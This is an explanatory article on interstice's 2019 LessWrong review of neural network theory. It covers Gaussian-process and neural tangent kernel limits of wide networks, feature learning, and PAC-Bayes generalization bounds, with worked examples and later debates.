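# "Recent Progress in the Theory of Neural Networks" by interstice (2019)

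## The 2019 post, and very wide networks before training

"Recent Progress in the Theory of Neural Networks" is a review of mathematical research on neural networks, the family of programs behind most of today's artificial intelligence. A pseudonymous writer, interstice, published it on 4 December 2019 on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed the risks of advanced AI. It was aimed at people interested in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. According to interstice, common wisdom held that neural networks were "matrix multiplications that nobody understands", products of trial and error that theory could not explain.

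The review was meant to show that this view was out of date. It covers three questions: what a network computes at the start, when its internal settings are random; what training does to the network; and why a network that fits its training examples also works on new ones. For the first two, interstice described the understanding as "arguably complete", though only for networks of unlimited width, and reported some progress on the third. In the last part, on alignment, interstice judged the theory not yet directly useful but possibly crucial later.

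The post's early reception was modest. A stored copy of the archive shows it with 83 points and nine comments, while an essay on reading papers that johnswentworth had posted two hours earlier had 165 points. Issue 77 of the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's digest of alignment research, listed the post's title and author near the end without a summary, but summarized several other pieces on why networks generalize at length. One commenter, who had heard of the post's first main result only about a month before and had not yet read the papers, thanked interstice for the overview.

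### The basic vocabulary

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into an output, such as a score for "cat". One or more hidden layers of neurons, or hidden units, lie between the input and the output. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number called a weight and adds up the products, usually with one more adjustable number called the bias. It then applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In a fully connected network, every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer.

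Training begins with examples whose right answers are known. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers, and gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps. Each step calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Besides reaching a low loss on the training examples, a useful network must do well on inputs outside the training set, which is called generalization.

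Before running gradient descent, practitioners draw a network's initial weights at random, typically from a Gaussian (normal) distribution centered on zero, so an untrained network computes a random function. The distribution of these functions is hard to work with exactly for a network of ordinary size, but it becomes simple as the width, the number of neurons in each hidden layer, grows without bound. Grosse (2021), in *Infinite Limits and Overparameterization*, compared this to the ideal gas law, noting that many systems get simpler at a large scale because one can summarize the behavior of their parts statistically.

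### Gaussian processes

In this infinite-width limit, the random function follows a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions f such that, for any finite set of inputs x₁, …, x_N, the values f(x₁), …, f(x_N) have a joint Gaussian distribution.

A Gaussian process is completely determined by its mean function and its covariance function. The mean function μ(x) is the average of f(x) over all draws. The covariance function K(x, x′), also called the kernel, measures how strongly f(x) and f(x′) vary together. If the covariance is high, a random function that is large at x is probably large at x′ too, whereas if it is zero, knowing one value doesn't help predict the other. For the networks here, the mean is zero everywhere because positive and negative output weights are equally likely, so the kernel alone determines the process.

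### Neal's argument for one hidden layer

The result goes back to Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto. Neal came to it from Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs held before seeing data. *Priors for Infinite Networks* (Neal, 1994) points out that a prior over a network's weights has no direct meaning and matters only through the prior over functions that it implies. Neal showed that one can choose the weight prior so that the implied distribution over functions approaches a limit as the number of hidden units grows. With this approach, one doesn't need to keep the network small to avoid overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the training data.

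The argument is short. Take a network with H hidden units and one output:

f(x) = V₁h₁(x) + … + V_H h_H(x), with h_k(x) = σ(W_k · x).

Here σ is the activation function, W_k is the list of weights leading into hidden unit k, and V_k is the weight leading out of it. Including biases would change nothing essential. All the weights are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero.

For any N inputs, hidden unit k produces a list of N numbers, one per input. The numbers in a list depend on each other, since they all come from the same W_k, and in general they are not Gaussian. But different hidden units have independent weights from the same distribution, so their lists are independent and identically distributed, and remain so after each is multiplied by its own V_k. The network's outputs at the N inputs are the sum of these H multiplied lists. By the multidimensional central limit theorem, this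 sum approaches a joint Gaussian as H grows, provided the variances are finite and the scaling is right. Since this holds for any N inputs, the limit is by definition a Gaussian process.

The kernel follows from the same sum. In the average of f(x)f(x′), every product of two different output weights averages to zero, which leaves only the terms where a hidden unit meets itself. If each V_k has variance 1/H, these H equal terms add up to

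K(x, x′) = E[σ(W · x) σ(W · x′)],

where E stands for the average over the random weights of a single hidden unit.

In two places, interstice mistakenly wrote that the variance of the weights shrinks as 1/√H. The standard deviation shrinks as 1/√H, so the variance shrinks as 1/H. Neal (2012), in *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, a set of lecture slides, stated the rule correctly and applied it: in going from 1 hidden unit to 100, Neal cut the standard deviation of the output weights from 4 to 4/√100, or 0.4. With 10,000 hidden units and a weight variance of 1/H, the variance of the output is a sum of 10,000 terms of about 1/10,000 each, so the output stays of order one. With a weight variance of 1/√H, each term would be a hundred times larger, and so would the variance of the output. That variance would keep growing as √H, so the output would have no limit as the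 network widened. Interstice wrote that the scaling stops values from blowing up, which is true only of the correct version.

The other settings also shape the random functions. According to Neal's slides, the spread of the weights into the hidden layer controls how wiggly the functions are when H is large, and the spread of the hidden biases controls the range of inputs over which they wiggle.

The post also gives Neal slightly too much credit by attributing to him the result for fully connected networks in general, since his proof covers only one hidden layer. As Williams observed in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, Neal proved that a limiting Gaussian process exists but did not give the covariance function needed to make predictions. Williams worked out that function for certain activation functions. The Gaussian limit also depends on the prior. Neal got quite different behavior when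 he drew output weights from non-Gaussian stable distributions, which are heavy-tailed, with single weights that can be so large that the sum never averages out.

### More layers, and other architectures

The post extends the argument to deeper networks by induction. Suppose that the summed inputs to the neurons of one layer, before the activation function, are independent draws from the same Gaussian process. After the activation function is applied to each, the results are no longer Gaussian, but they are still independent and identically distributed. The next layer adds them up with fresh random weights, so the central limit theorem applies again. A fixed formula gives each layer's kernel from the previous one, so one can compute the kernel of a network of any depth layer by layer.

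Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, made this argument by letting the first hidden layer become infinitely wide, then the second, and so on, which guarantees that the input to each new layer is already exactly Gaussian. In a real network, all the layers are finite at once, so the neurons in a layer are uncorrelated but not independent. This leaves a gap in the induction, because one layer might approach the Gaussian limit slowly enough to disturb the next.

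In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Matthews, Rowland and colleagues proved convergence when all the hidden layers grow at the same time, even at different rates. Their one condition on the activation function is that its size stay below c + m|u| for an input u and some constants c and m. The ReLU and the sigmoid (an older, S-shaped activation function) both meet it. An exponential does not, and could produce extreme values often enough for the theorem to fail. Interstice correctly remarked in a footnote that the sequential and simultaneous limits give the same answer, but the easy induction proves only the sequential case.

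The result also holds for many architectures that are not fully connected. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, derived kernels for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and for residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output. They noted the same limit for the attention layers used in language models. The "width" of a convolutional network is its number of filters, and the sizes of the image and of each filter stay fixed as it grows. Greg Yang's *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) gave a general theorem for architectures that reuse the same weights in several places, provided that the final layer's weights are independent of all the others. The post's claim that the limit holds for "pretty much all" architectures then in use was fair.

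These results would matter little if real networks were far from the limit. Matthews and colleagues used Bayesian inference to compare finite networks with the matching Gaussian processes, and found close agreement on five of six datasets. The sampling they used for the finite networks takes so much computation that the problems had to be small. Lee and colleagues worked at a larger scale, with handwritten digits and small color photographs. As they widened networks trained by gradient methods, accuracy approached that of the Gaussian process, which usually did better than the finite networks. The Gaussian process was also less certain where the trained networks made larger errors. This second comparison is between Bayesian prediction and gradient training, which are different procedures, so the agreement is suggestive but does not confirm the theorem, which concerns only random networks.

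### A worked example

A ReLU network with one hidden layer shows how much the kernel alone determines. Let

f(x) = √(2/H) × [V₁ relu(W₁ · x) + … + V_H relu(W_H · x)],

where all the weights are standard normal draws (mean 0, variance 1) and every input x is a list of numbers of length 1 in the geometric sense. The factor √(2/H) does the scaling. Let t be the angle between two inputs x and x′, in radians. Then W_k · x and W_k · x′ are Gaussian, each with variance 1, and their covariance is cos t. Lee and colleagues credit the formula for the average product of two such ReLU outputs to Cho and Saul, who published it in 2009. Doubling it, because of the 2 in the scaling factor, gives

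K(x, x′) = (sin t + (π − t) cos t) / π.

For identical inputs, t = 0 and the covariance is 1, which is also the variance of f at every input. The covariance is about 0.609 at 60 degrees, 1/π (about 0.318) at 90 degrees, and zero for opposite inputs. One can check the 90-degree value by hand, because W_k · x and W_k · x′ are then independent and the ReLU of a standard normal variable averages 1/√(2π), about 0.399. Squaring this average and doubling the result gives 1/π. Perpendicular inputs have positive covariance because ReLU outputs are never negative.

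Suppose we learn that f(x₁) = 1 and want to predict f(x₂), where x₂ is perpendicular to x₁. For Gaussian distributions, the updated expectation is kᵀC⁻¹y, in the notation of Neal's slides. Here y lists the observed values, C holds the covariances among the function's values at the observed inputs, and k holds the covariances between those values and the value at the new input. With this one observation, y = 1, C = 1 and k = 0.318, so the expected value of f(x₂) rises from 0 to 0.318. Its variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.318², about 0.90, so most of the uncertainty remains.

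C starts to matter when there are two observations. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be perpendicular to one another, and let f(x₁) = f(x₂) = 1. The formula gives an expected f(x₃) of 0.483. Adding the two separate effects would give 0.637, which is too high because the observations are correlated, so part of the second was predictable from the first.

Adding a second hidden layer with the same scaling raises the covariance for perpendicular inputs from 0.318 to about 0.494, and a third raises it to about 0.605. Each value comes from applying the same formula, with the previous layer's covariance as the cosine of the new angle. As depth increases, the covariance approaches 1, so a very deep random network of this kind gives almost the same output for every input. The scaling puts the ReLU network on what Bahri and colleagues call the critical line, where this convergence is slow. On one side of that line,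 inputs become alike exponentially fast with depth, and such networks are hard to train.

The predictions in this example come from Bayesian conditioning, not gradient descent. It is like drawing an enormous number of random networks, keeping only those whose output at x₁ is very close to 1, and averaging their outputs at x₂. In practice, people take one random network and adjust its weights step by step. Grosse's lecture accordingly treats wide Bayesian networks and gradient descent on wide networks as two separate limits, and the second has its own kernel, the neural tangent kernel.

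## Training very wide networks: the neural tangent kernel and what it leaves out

The kernel for gradient descent comes from asking how a training step on one input changes the output at another. Let f(x) be a network's output at x, and let the gradient ∇f(x) list how fast that output changes with each weight and bias. Suppose the right answer at x₁ is y₁ and the loss is half the squared error. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the list of weights, θ, by

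Δθ = −η (f(x₁) − y₁) ∇f(x₁).

If the step is small, the output at another input x₂ changes by the inner product of ∇f(x₂) and Δθ:

Δf(x₂) ≈ −η (f(x₁) − y₁) Θ(x₁, x₂), where Θ(x₁, x₂) = ∇f(x₁) · ∇f(x₂).

Θ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. When it is large and positive, a step that raises the output at x₁ also raises the output at x₂, and when it is zero, the step leaves the output at x₂ unchanged. With many training examples, their effects on the output at x₂ add up.

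This holds for a network of any size, but the gradients depend on the weights, so Θ is random at the start and changes at every step. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in the infinite-width limit of a fully connected network, Θ converges to a deterministic kernel at the start of training and stays constant during training. This kernel depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights.

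The proofs treat gradient descent as continuous and let the layers become infinitely wide one after another. The second result also assumes an activation function with a bounded second derivative, which rules out the ReLU. Jacot and colleagues thought this condition unnecessary and used ReLU networks in their experiments. Over 200 training steps, the kernel of a network with 500 neurons per layer grew noticeably, while that of a network with 10,000 hardly changed.

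### From a fixed kernel to kernel regression

If the gradients stay fixed, the network behaves like its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

This approximation is linear in the weights, though not in x, so training it is ordinary linear regression with the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀) as fixed features of each input.

The linear model also explains why very wide networks reach zero training error. Let r be the vector of errors on the N training inputs, and let Θ also stand for the N × N matrix of kernel values between those inputs. Under continuous gradient descent, with a suitable unit of time, r changes at the rate −Θr. The component of r along each eigenvector of Θ therefore shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. If every eigenvalue is positive, every error goes to zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that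 the eigenvalues are all positive when the inputs are distinct points on a sphere and the activation function is not a polynomial. Networks in general have no such guarantee, and their loss can have poor minima where gradient descent gets stuck.

Training ends at the function

f_end(x) = f₀(x) + kᵀΘ⁻¹(y − y₀).

Here f₀ is the random function at the start of training, y₀ lists its values at the training inputs, y lists the correct outputs, and k lists the kernel values between x and each training input. This formula is kernel regression, and if f₀ is zero, it matches the formula for Bayesian prediction with a Gaussian process, with the NTK in place of the covariance.

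### The ReLU example with both layers trained

Suppose gradient descent adjusts both V and W in the one-hidden-layer ReLU network from the previous section. The gradient of the network's output with respect to the output weight V_k is √(2/H) relu(W_k · x). For two inputs of length 1 separated by an angle t, multiplying these gradients and summing over the hidden units gives the covariance from before, (sin t + (π − t) cos t) / π.

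The gradient with respect to W_k is √(2/H) V_k x if the hidden unit is active at x (that is, if W_k · x is positive) and zero otherwise. A fraction (π − t)/2π of the units are active at both inputs, and V_k² averages 1, so these gradients contribute (π − t) cos t / π. Together,

Θ(x, x′) = (sin t + 2(π − t) cos t) / π.

The kernel is 2 for identical inputs and 1/π, about 0.318, for perpendicular ones. If the network's output starts at zero and training fits f(x₁) = 1, then f(x₂) becomes 0.318/2, or about 0.159, for an x₂ perpendicular to x₁. Random initialization gives the same value on average.

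For an input perpendicular to x₁, the Bayesian calculation gave a prediction of 0.318, and gradient descent on the output weights alone would give the same. This is twice the prediction when both layers train, because changes to the hidden weights then account for half of the increase in f(x₁) but have no effect on the output at a perpendicular input. At 60 degrees they have some effect, and the prediction is 0.471, compared with 0.609 when only the output weights train.

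### The evidence in 2019, and its limits

Interstice argued that kernel-like behavior explained at least some of the success of real networks. The main evidence came from image classification. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, 2019) gave the first efficient exact method for computing the NTK of convolutional networks and tested the kernel on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes. The kernel classified 77% of the test images correctly. This was 10 points above the previous best for a pure kernel method and about 6 points below the corresponding finite network trained without aids such as batch normalization.

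Whether an NTK does worse than its network, as the post said it usually does, depends on the architecture. In a large set of experiments, *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, 2020) found that kernels did better than finite fully connected networks but worse than finite convolutional ones. Two common practices, large learning rates and weight decay (which steadily pulls weights toward zero), broke the correspondence between finite and infinite networks.

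Interstice acknowledged another limit: with standard methods, the computation needed to solve the regression grows as the cube of the number of examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ImageNet, a much harder collection, has about 1.3 million, so ImageNet would take more than 15,000 times as much computation. Interstice knew of nobody who had tried the method on ImageNet.

The other limit is that networks can provably do better than kernels on some tasks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes a family of such results in which the right answer depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input. A network can learn to rely on those directions, so it needs fewer examples than a kernel method, whose measure of similarity is fixed in advance. The post's claim that there are problems "no kernel-based method can solve" is too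 strong for these results, which concern how much data a method needs.

The infinite-width NTK is an extreme case of the lazy regime, in which the weights move so little that the linear approximation holds throughout training. Finite networks can be lazy too. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons is trained to match the output of a network with three. When the output is multiplied by 0.1, the hidden weights grow and cluster around the directions of the smaller network's three neurons. When it is multiplied by 30, the loss still falls, but the hidden weights hardly move.

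### The 2021 post: hidden neurons that do not change

In 2021, interstice published a more critical post on the subject, *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* (GP stands for Gaussian process). A network learns features when its hidden neurons come to represent things that matter for the task, such as curves, elements of grammar or cats. This does not happen in the NTK limit, so a car detector would have to be present by chance before training.

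Each neuron in a very wide network barely changes during training because its gradients are small. With the usual scaling, the weight from a hidden neuron to the output is about 1/√H. Gradient descent adjusts each neuron in proportion to its effect on the output, so the neuron's response also changes by about 1/√H, which shrinks toward zero as the network widens. The output still changes because H neurons each contribute a change of about 1/√H × 1/√H = 1/H, all in the same direction. A footnote in the post gives 1/H as the change needed in each neuron, but that is the change in the neuron's contribution to the output. In the worked example with 10,000 hidden units, fitting f(x₁) = 1 shifts a typical unit's summed input, which has a typical size of 1, by about 0.005. These shifts account for half of the change in the output.

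Interstice credited the argument to Greg Yang, particularly Yang and Hu's *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020). The argument matters most in practice for transfer learning, in which engineers train a network on one task and then adapt it to another, often with much less data. A common method is to keep the hidden layers and train a new output layer. If the hidden layers still have the same kernel as at random initialization, the earlier training does not help with the new task. Yang and Hu proved that, in the NTK limit, it also does not help if one replaces the output layer and then retrains the whole network.

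John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, disputed this in the comments. One step of gradient descent does not fit the training data, Wentworth pointed out, so what matters is how far the neurons have moved by the time training converges. Interstice answered that the result holds after any number of steps, and Wentworth accepted the argument in the original NTK paper. (Yang and Hu's version is more careful: it covers any number of steps that does not grow with the width.)

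Wentworth still doubted the interpretation, because researchers often find meaningful features in weighted combinations of many neurons, and a combination can change noticeably even if each neuron barely changes. Interstice agreed that some combinations change, including one built from the output's gradient, but expected almost all the others to stay the same.

Wentworth also argued that transfer learning is possible with a fixed kernel. Training on the second task starts from the function learned on the first, and when there are more weights than examples, the starting point affects where training ends. In reply, interstice admitted to having been "a bit careless" and revised the claim to say that the NTK does "the minimal amount of transfer learning possible".

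The regression formula shows how little pretraining helps in the NTK limit. With the pretrained function as f₀, training corrects it at the new examples and, through the kernel, at similar inputs, but otherwise leaves the old outputs in place. Those outputs help only if they happen to agree with the new answers. Suppose that both tasks depend on recognizing eyes. In the NTK limit, the first task helps with the second only if eyes affect the answer in the same way in both, and if the sign of the second task's answers were reversed, pretraining would hurt. A network with a neuron that detects eyes could use that neuron for the second task with either sign.

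### How large is the gap on real tasks?

Wentworth's broadest objection was that kernels already seemed to match networks on the tasks where people had compared them. If so, either features matter little to performance, or the claim that kernels lack them was flawed. Interstice replied that those tasks were easy, and cited a study in which the gap in accuracy grew with difficulty, from 0.5 points on MNIST (handwritten digits) to 13 on CIFAR-10 and 18 on part of ImageNet. A commenter found this moderately persuasive.

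The figures match those that Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) reported in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*. They trained the convolutional networks LeNet and AlexNet, alongside linearized versions with gradients fixed at their starting values. The ImageNet task was to tell apart ten kinds of snake.

| Network and data | Test accuracy at ordinary width (%) | Gap (points) | Test accuracy when widened (%) | Gap (points) |
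|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.2, linearized 93.2 | 6.0 | 99.4, linearized 98.9 (60 times wider) | 0.5 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 62.5, linearized 42.3 | 20.2 | 78.8, linearized 65.6 (60 times wider) | 13.2 |
| AlexNet, snakes | 53.8, linearized 35.2 | 18.6 | 57.0, linearized 39.2 (4 times wider) | 17.8 |

The steady rise that interstice described appears only in the widened networks. At ordinary width, the largest gap is on CIFAR-10. Comparing the widened networks is also not quite fair, because the gap tends to shrink with width and memory limits kept the researchers from widening AlexNet more than fourfold. The snake results also come from single runs with 500 test images, so differences of a point or two mean little.

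The linearized networks also fit their training data poorly, so the gap is not purely a matter of generalization. Interstice described their results as coming from "solving the NTK", but Samarin and colleagues trained them by gradient descent. At ordinary width, they classified only 42.9% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 54.7% of the snake training images correctly. Linearized LeNet could not have fitted CIFAR-10 in any case, because it has only about 60,000 weights to match 500,000 values, ten outputs for each of 50,000 images. The study is good evidence that these networks are not lazy at ordinary width, but weak evidence that the accuracy lost to laziness rises steadily with task difficulty.

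### Two ways to get feature learning back

The lack of feature learning comes from how the network is scaled, and infinitely wide networks can learn features under a different scaling. Dividing the sum over hidden neurons by H instead of √H makes the initial function shrink to zero as the network widens, because the random contributions average out. Each neuron then has so little influence that the output can change appreciably only if the neurons themselves do, which happens if the learning rate grows in proportion to the width. According to Simon and colleagues, several groups worked out this "mean-field" limit for networks with one hidden layer, and others, including Yang and Hu, later extended it to any depth.

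Yang and Hu also classified every way of scaling the initial weights and learning rates by powers of the width. They set aside those for which training blows up or leaves the function unchanged, and proved that each of the rest gives either feature learning or kernel regression in the infinite-width limit, but not both. The proof covers the tanh activation and a smooth approximation to the ReLU. The default scaling in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, gives kernel regression in this limit when the learning rate is low enough for training to be stable. Real networks with that scaling still learn features because their width is finite.

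They tested their own scaling, the maximal update parametrization, on Word2Vec, an early method for representing words as lists of numbers. The networks had to complete analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" After training on 100 million characters of Wikipedia, the infinitely wide feature-learning network got 43.3% right and a finite one with 1,024 hidden neurons got 42.6%. The NTK got practically none right, since its word representations stay random and it is in effect guessing among some 71,000 words. The networks were simple, with one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, because the feature-learning limit takes a great deal of computation for anything more complex. Interstice mentioned this drawback, and also that practitioners scaled their networks differently. The second point has since weakened. With the new scaling, the best learning rate stays almost constant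 as the width grows, and Simon and colleagues report that engineers can therefore tune a small model and reuse its settings for a large one.

The other approach keeps the usual scaling but gives up infinite width. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) treats the infinite-width limit "only as a starting point" and adds corrections in powers of 1/width. The leading term is the fixed kernel. The first correction includes how the NTK changes during training, an effect that requires a hidden layer and grows with depth. The resulting model still resembles regression, but its features adapt to the data. A 2022 post by another writer, "More Recent Progress in the Theory of Neural Networks", recommended the book to alignment researchers as a way around the main shortcoming of the work interstice reviewed.

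In Roberts and Yaida's approach, feature learning weakens as a network of fixed depth gets wider. When a commenter asked in 2021 whether it should disappear as networks grow, interstice replied that developers usually add depth as well, and that the ratio of depth to width is what matters. By contrast, with Yang and Hu's scaling, networks of any width still learn features, and wider networks did better in their experiments.

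### Does a theory of generalization need features?

The question came up again in October 2022, in the comments on *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, an introduction to the subject written in a training program for alignment researchers, with Wentworth as mentor. Interstice praised it but noted that the NTK cannot explain feature learning or transfer learning. The person who replied accepted the point about transfer but not the one about features, arguing that Bayesian inference only multiplies a prior by a likelihood and develops no features. The same is true, they argued, of Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that favors hypotheses with short programs. On this view, a prior that generalized just as networks do would be a useful theory of generalization even if it did not describe neurons, and finite networks might do better than the NTK simply because their implicit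 prior is slightly better.

Interstice answered that researchers can look inside a network and see neurons that have learned to detect curves or dogs' noses. These features make pretraining on a related task useful, so it would be "a weird coincidence" if they did nothing to help a network trained on only one task.

The reply is right in principle for a single task, because one could predict what a network will do on new inputs from a prior over functions, without describing its hidden layers. The fixed NTK is not that prior, because networks provably need less data than it does on some tasks. Transfer is harder to explain with a theory of functions alone. Yang and Hu pointed out that the current function determines how a network will respond to further training in the kernel limit, but not in a feature-learning limit. Two networks can then give the same output for every input and still learn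 differently from the next example, because their hidden layers differ.

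## Why trained networks work on new data: error bounds and simplicity

The theory of very wide networks explains how training fits the examples, but many functions fit the same examples, and most of them are useless on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a network's architecture does little to rule these out. They gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a random label and trained standard networks on them. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, fitted all 50,000 random labels and scored 9.78% on the test images, no better than guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, it again fitted every training image but scored 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

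Most theory until then had bounded the gap between training error and error on new data by measuring how flexible a whole class of functions is. Rademacher complexity, for instance, measures how closely the best function in the class can match random labels. If the class can match them perfectly, its complexity is as high as possible and the bound is vacuous. Standard techniques like weight decay and random cropping of the images did not explain the result either, since they raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. The architecture, the training method and the images were the same for true and random labels, so an explanation has to take the labels into account.

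### A bound that depends on what the network learned

Interstice turned to PAC-Bayes bounds, at the time the only method that had given non-vacuous results on real datasets. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) One first chooses a prior P, a probability distribution over the weights, without looking at the data. Training then yields a second distribution Q, such as a Gaussian centered on the trained weights. In a standard form that Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, dates to the 1990s, the following holds for every Q at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

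E(Q) ≤ Ê(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(N/δ) + 2) / (2N − 1)].

Networks drawn from Q have an average error rate of E(Q) on new data and Ê(Q) on the training set. N is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance of drawing a training set for which the bound fails. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(Q/P) over weights drawn from Q. It measures how much Q differs from P, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The bound requires the training examples to be independent draws from the same distribution as the new data.

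The post describes the limit as the square root of the divergence, without dividing by N, the number of training examples. Interstice gave the correct scaling, √(KL/N), in a comment. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, a divergence of 5,000 nats adds √(5,016/119,999), or about 0.20, to the training error, whereas the square root of 5,000 is about 71. At 200,000 nats, the correct formula adds 1.29, which makes the bound vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1.

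### Flat minima and short descriptions

A network with hundreds of thousands of weights can stay near 5,000 nats if most of its weights don't need precise values. Suppose that P gives a weight a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s, and Q gives it one with standard deviation r, centered a distance m away. That weight contributes

ln(s/r) + (r² + m²)/(2s²) − 1/2

nats to the divergence. While r is small compared with s, doubling r saves about 0.69 nats, which is one bit. A weight that can vary over the whole prior without harming the network costs nothing.

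A flat minimum is a solution whose weights can shift noticeably without raising the loss much. Such a solution has a short description because its weights can be written with fewer digits. The post cites the idea that gradient descent tends to find flat minima, which would help explain why its solutions generalize. But flatness depends on which weights are used to represent a function. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights into a neuron by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the function unchanged but makes the loss much more sensitive to some of the weights. Wilson accepts that flatness alone therefore can't determine how well a network generalizes, but argues that flatness and generalization are still associated because flat solutions are easier to compress.

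Dziugaite and Roy turned the idea into a bound in 2017, for networks that sorted MNIST digits into two groups. They centered the prior on the starting weights and used gradient descent to adjust Q until the bound was as low as possible. According to Wilson, the bound was non-vacuous for the true labels and vacuous for noisy ones, so it separates the two cases that Zhang and colleagues had posed.

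Zhou and colleagues made the connection to compression explicit with a prior over compressed files. In the simplest version of such a bound, a function h that takes C bits to store gets a prior probability P(h) of about 2^(−C). For any one function, the chance that the training error is too low by more than t is at most e^(−2Nt²). One picks a separate t for each function so that this chance equals δP(h):

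t = √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)].

These chances add up to at most δ, so with probability 1 − δ the bound holds for whichever function training selects. The value of t is small for short files and large for long ones. With 50,000 examples, a t of 0.1 allows a file of only about 1,000 nats, or 180 bytes. Zhou and colleagues guaranteed an accuracy of at least 54% on MNIST and 3.5% on ImageNet. Random guessing would give 10% and 0.1%, but ordinary networks get about 99% on MNIST.

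### The strongest recent bounds

The best bound Wilson reports for image classifiers is from Lotfi and colleagues. In 2022 they guaranteed, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights would have an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

Much of the later work concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Their loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, giving every token the same probability results in a loss of about 11 nats, so any upper bound above that is vacuous. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) works through a typical case with one weight for every 20 training tokens and 3 bits for each weight. The model stores about a tenth of a nat per training token, and its loss on new tokens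 is at most 1.8 nats above its training loss of about 2. This bound is far from vacuous but still loose, because an extra 1.8 nats means giving the correct token about a sixth as much probability as in training.

Finzi and colleagues also evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open language models, and found that it tightened with size. Larger models lose less accuracy when their weights are rounded, and their loss varies less from token to token. The guarantee covers only the next token after passages from the training text, not whole new documents, and it applies only to a rounded version of the model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that a bound for a compressed network may not hold for the original. An earlier result for LLaMA 2, for example, covers only a version with 2-bit weights.

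Bounds from 2026 cover more cases but are not always tight. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives an upper bound on the loss of GPT-2 Small of 14.84 bits per token, compared with a measured loss of 7.37 and 15.62 for random guessing. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with a measured 6.43 and 17.97 for guessing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers models that learn by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check.

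### What a bound explains

Testing a network on held-out data is a much easier way to find out how well it works than proving an error bound. A test on 10,000 held-out images gives 95% confidence that the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error. Interstice therefore valued bounds mainly as a test of theories, writing that an explanation of why networks generalize "ought to be able to produce non-trivial bounds".

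One commenter thought PAC-Bayes bounds could also be useful in practice when no data can be held out for testing, either because examples are scarce or because they form a single time series whose behavior changes. Interstice replied that the bounds do badly in these cases. If the data shift, a bound requires an assumption about how fast they shift, and recent performance might then give an equally good limit. If examples are scarce, dividing by N helps less. With 600 examples, even 100 nats adds 0.30 to the error bound. A more informative prior can help, and *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses such priors to bound the error of language-model prompts chosen with little data.

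In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter raised a deeper problem with the many bounds that rely on uniform convergence. Uniform convergence means that, on almost every training set, training error and true error are close for all the functions in some class at once. After Zhang and colleagues' result, researchers had tried to define smaller classes using properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights. Nagarajan and Kolter found that on MNIST the resulting bounds grew as they added training data, even though the test error fell.

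They also built cases in which no choice of class helps. In one, a network must classify points in 1,000 dimensions by whether they lie on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 1.1. A network with 100,000 hidden neurons learned to do this well on new points. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The altered set is as typical as the original, but the network got every point in it wrong, because its decision boundary bulges around each training point and gives the nearby point on the other sphere the same label. New points rarely land near a bulge. A bound that covers this network on all typical datasets must allow for a gap of almost 1, even if the class contains only networks that gradient descent produces. In his Alignment Newsletter summary, Rohin Shah valued the work for narrowing down the possible explanations.

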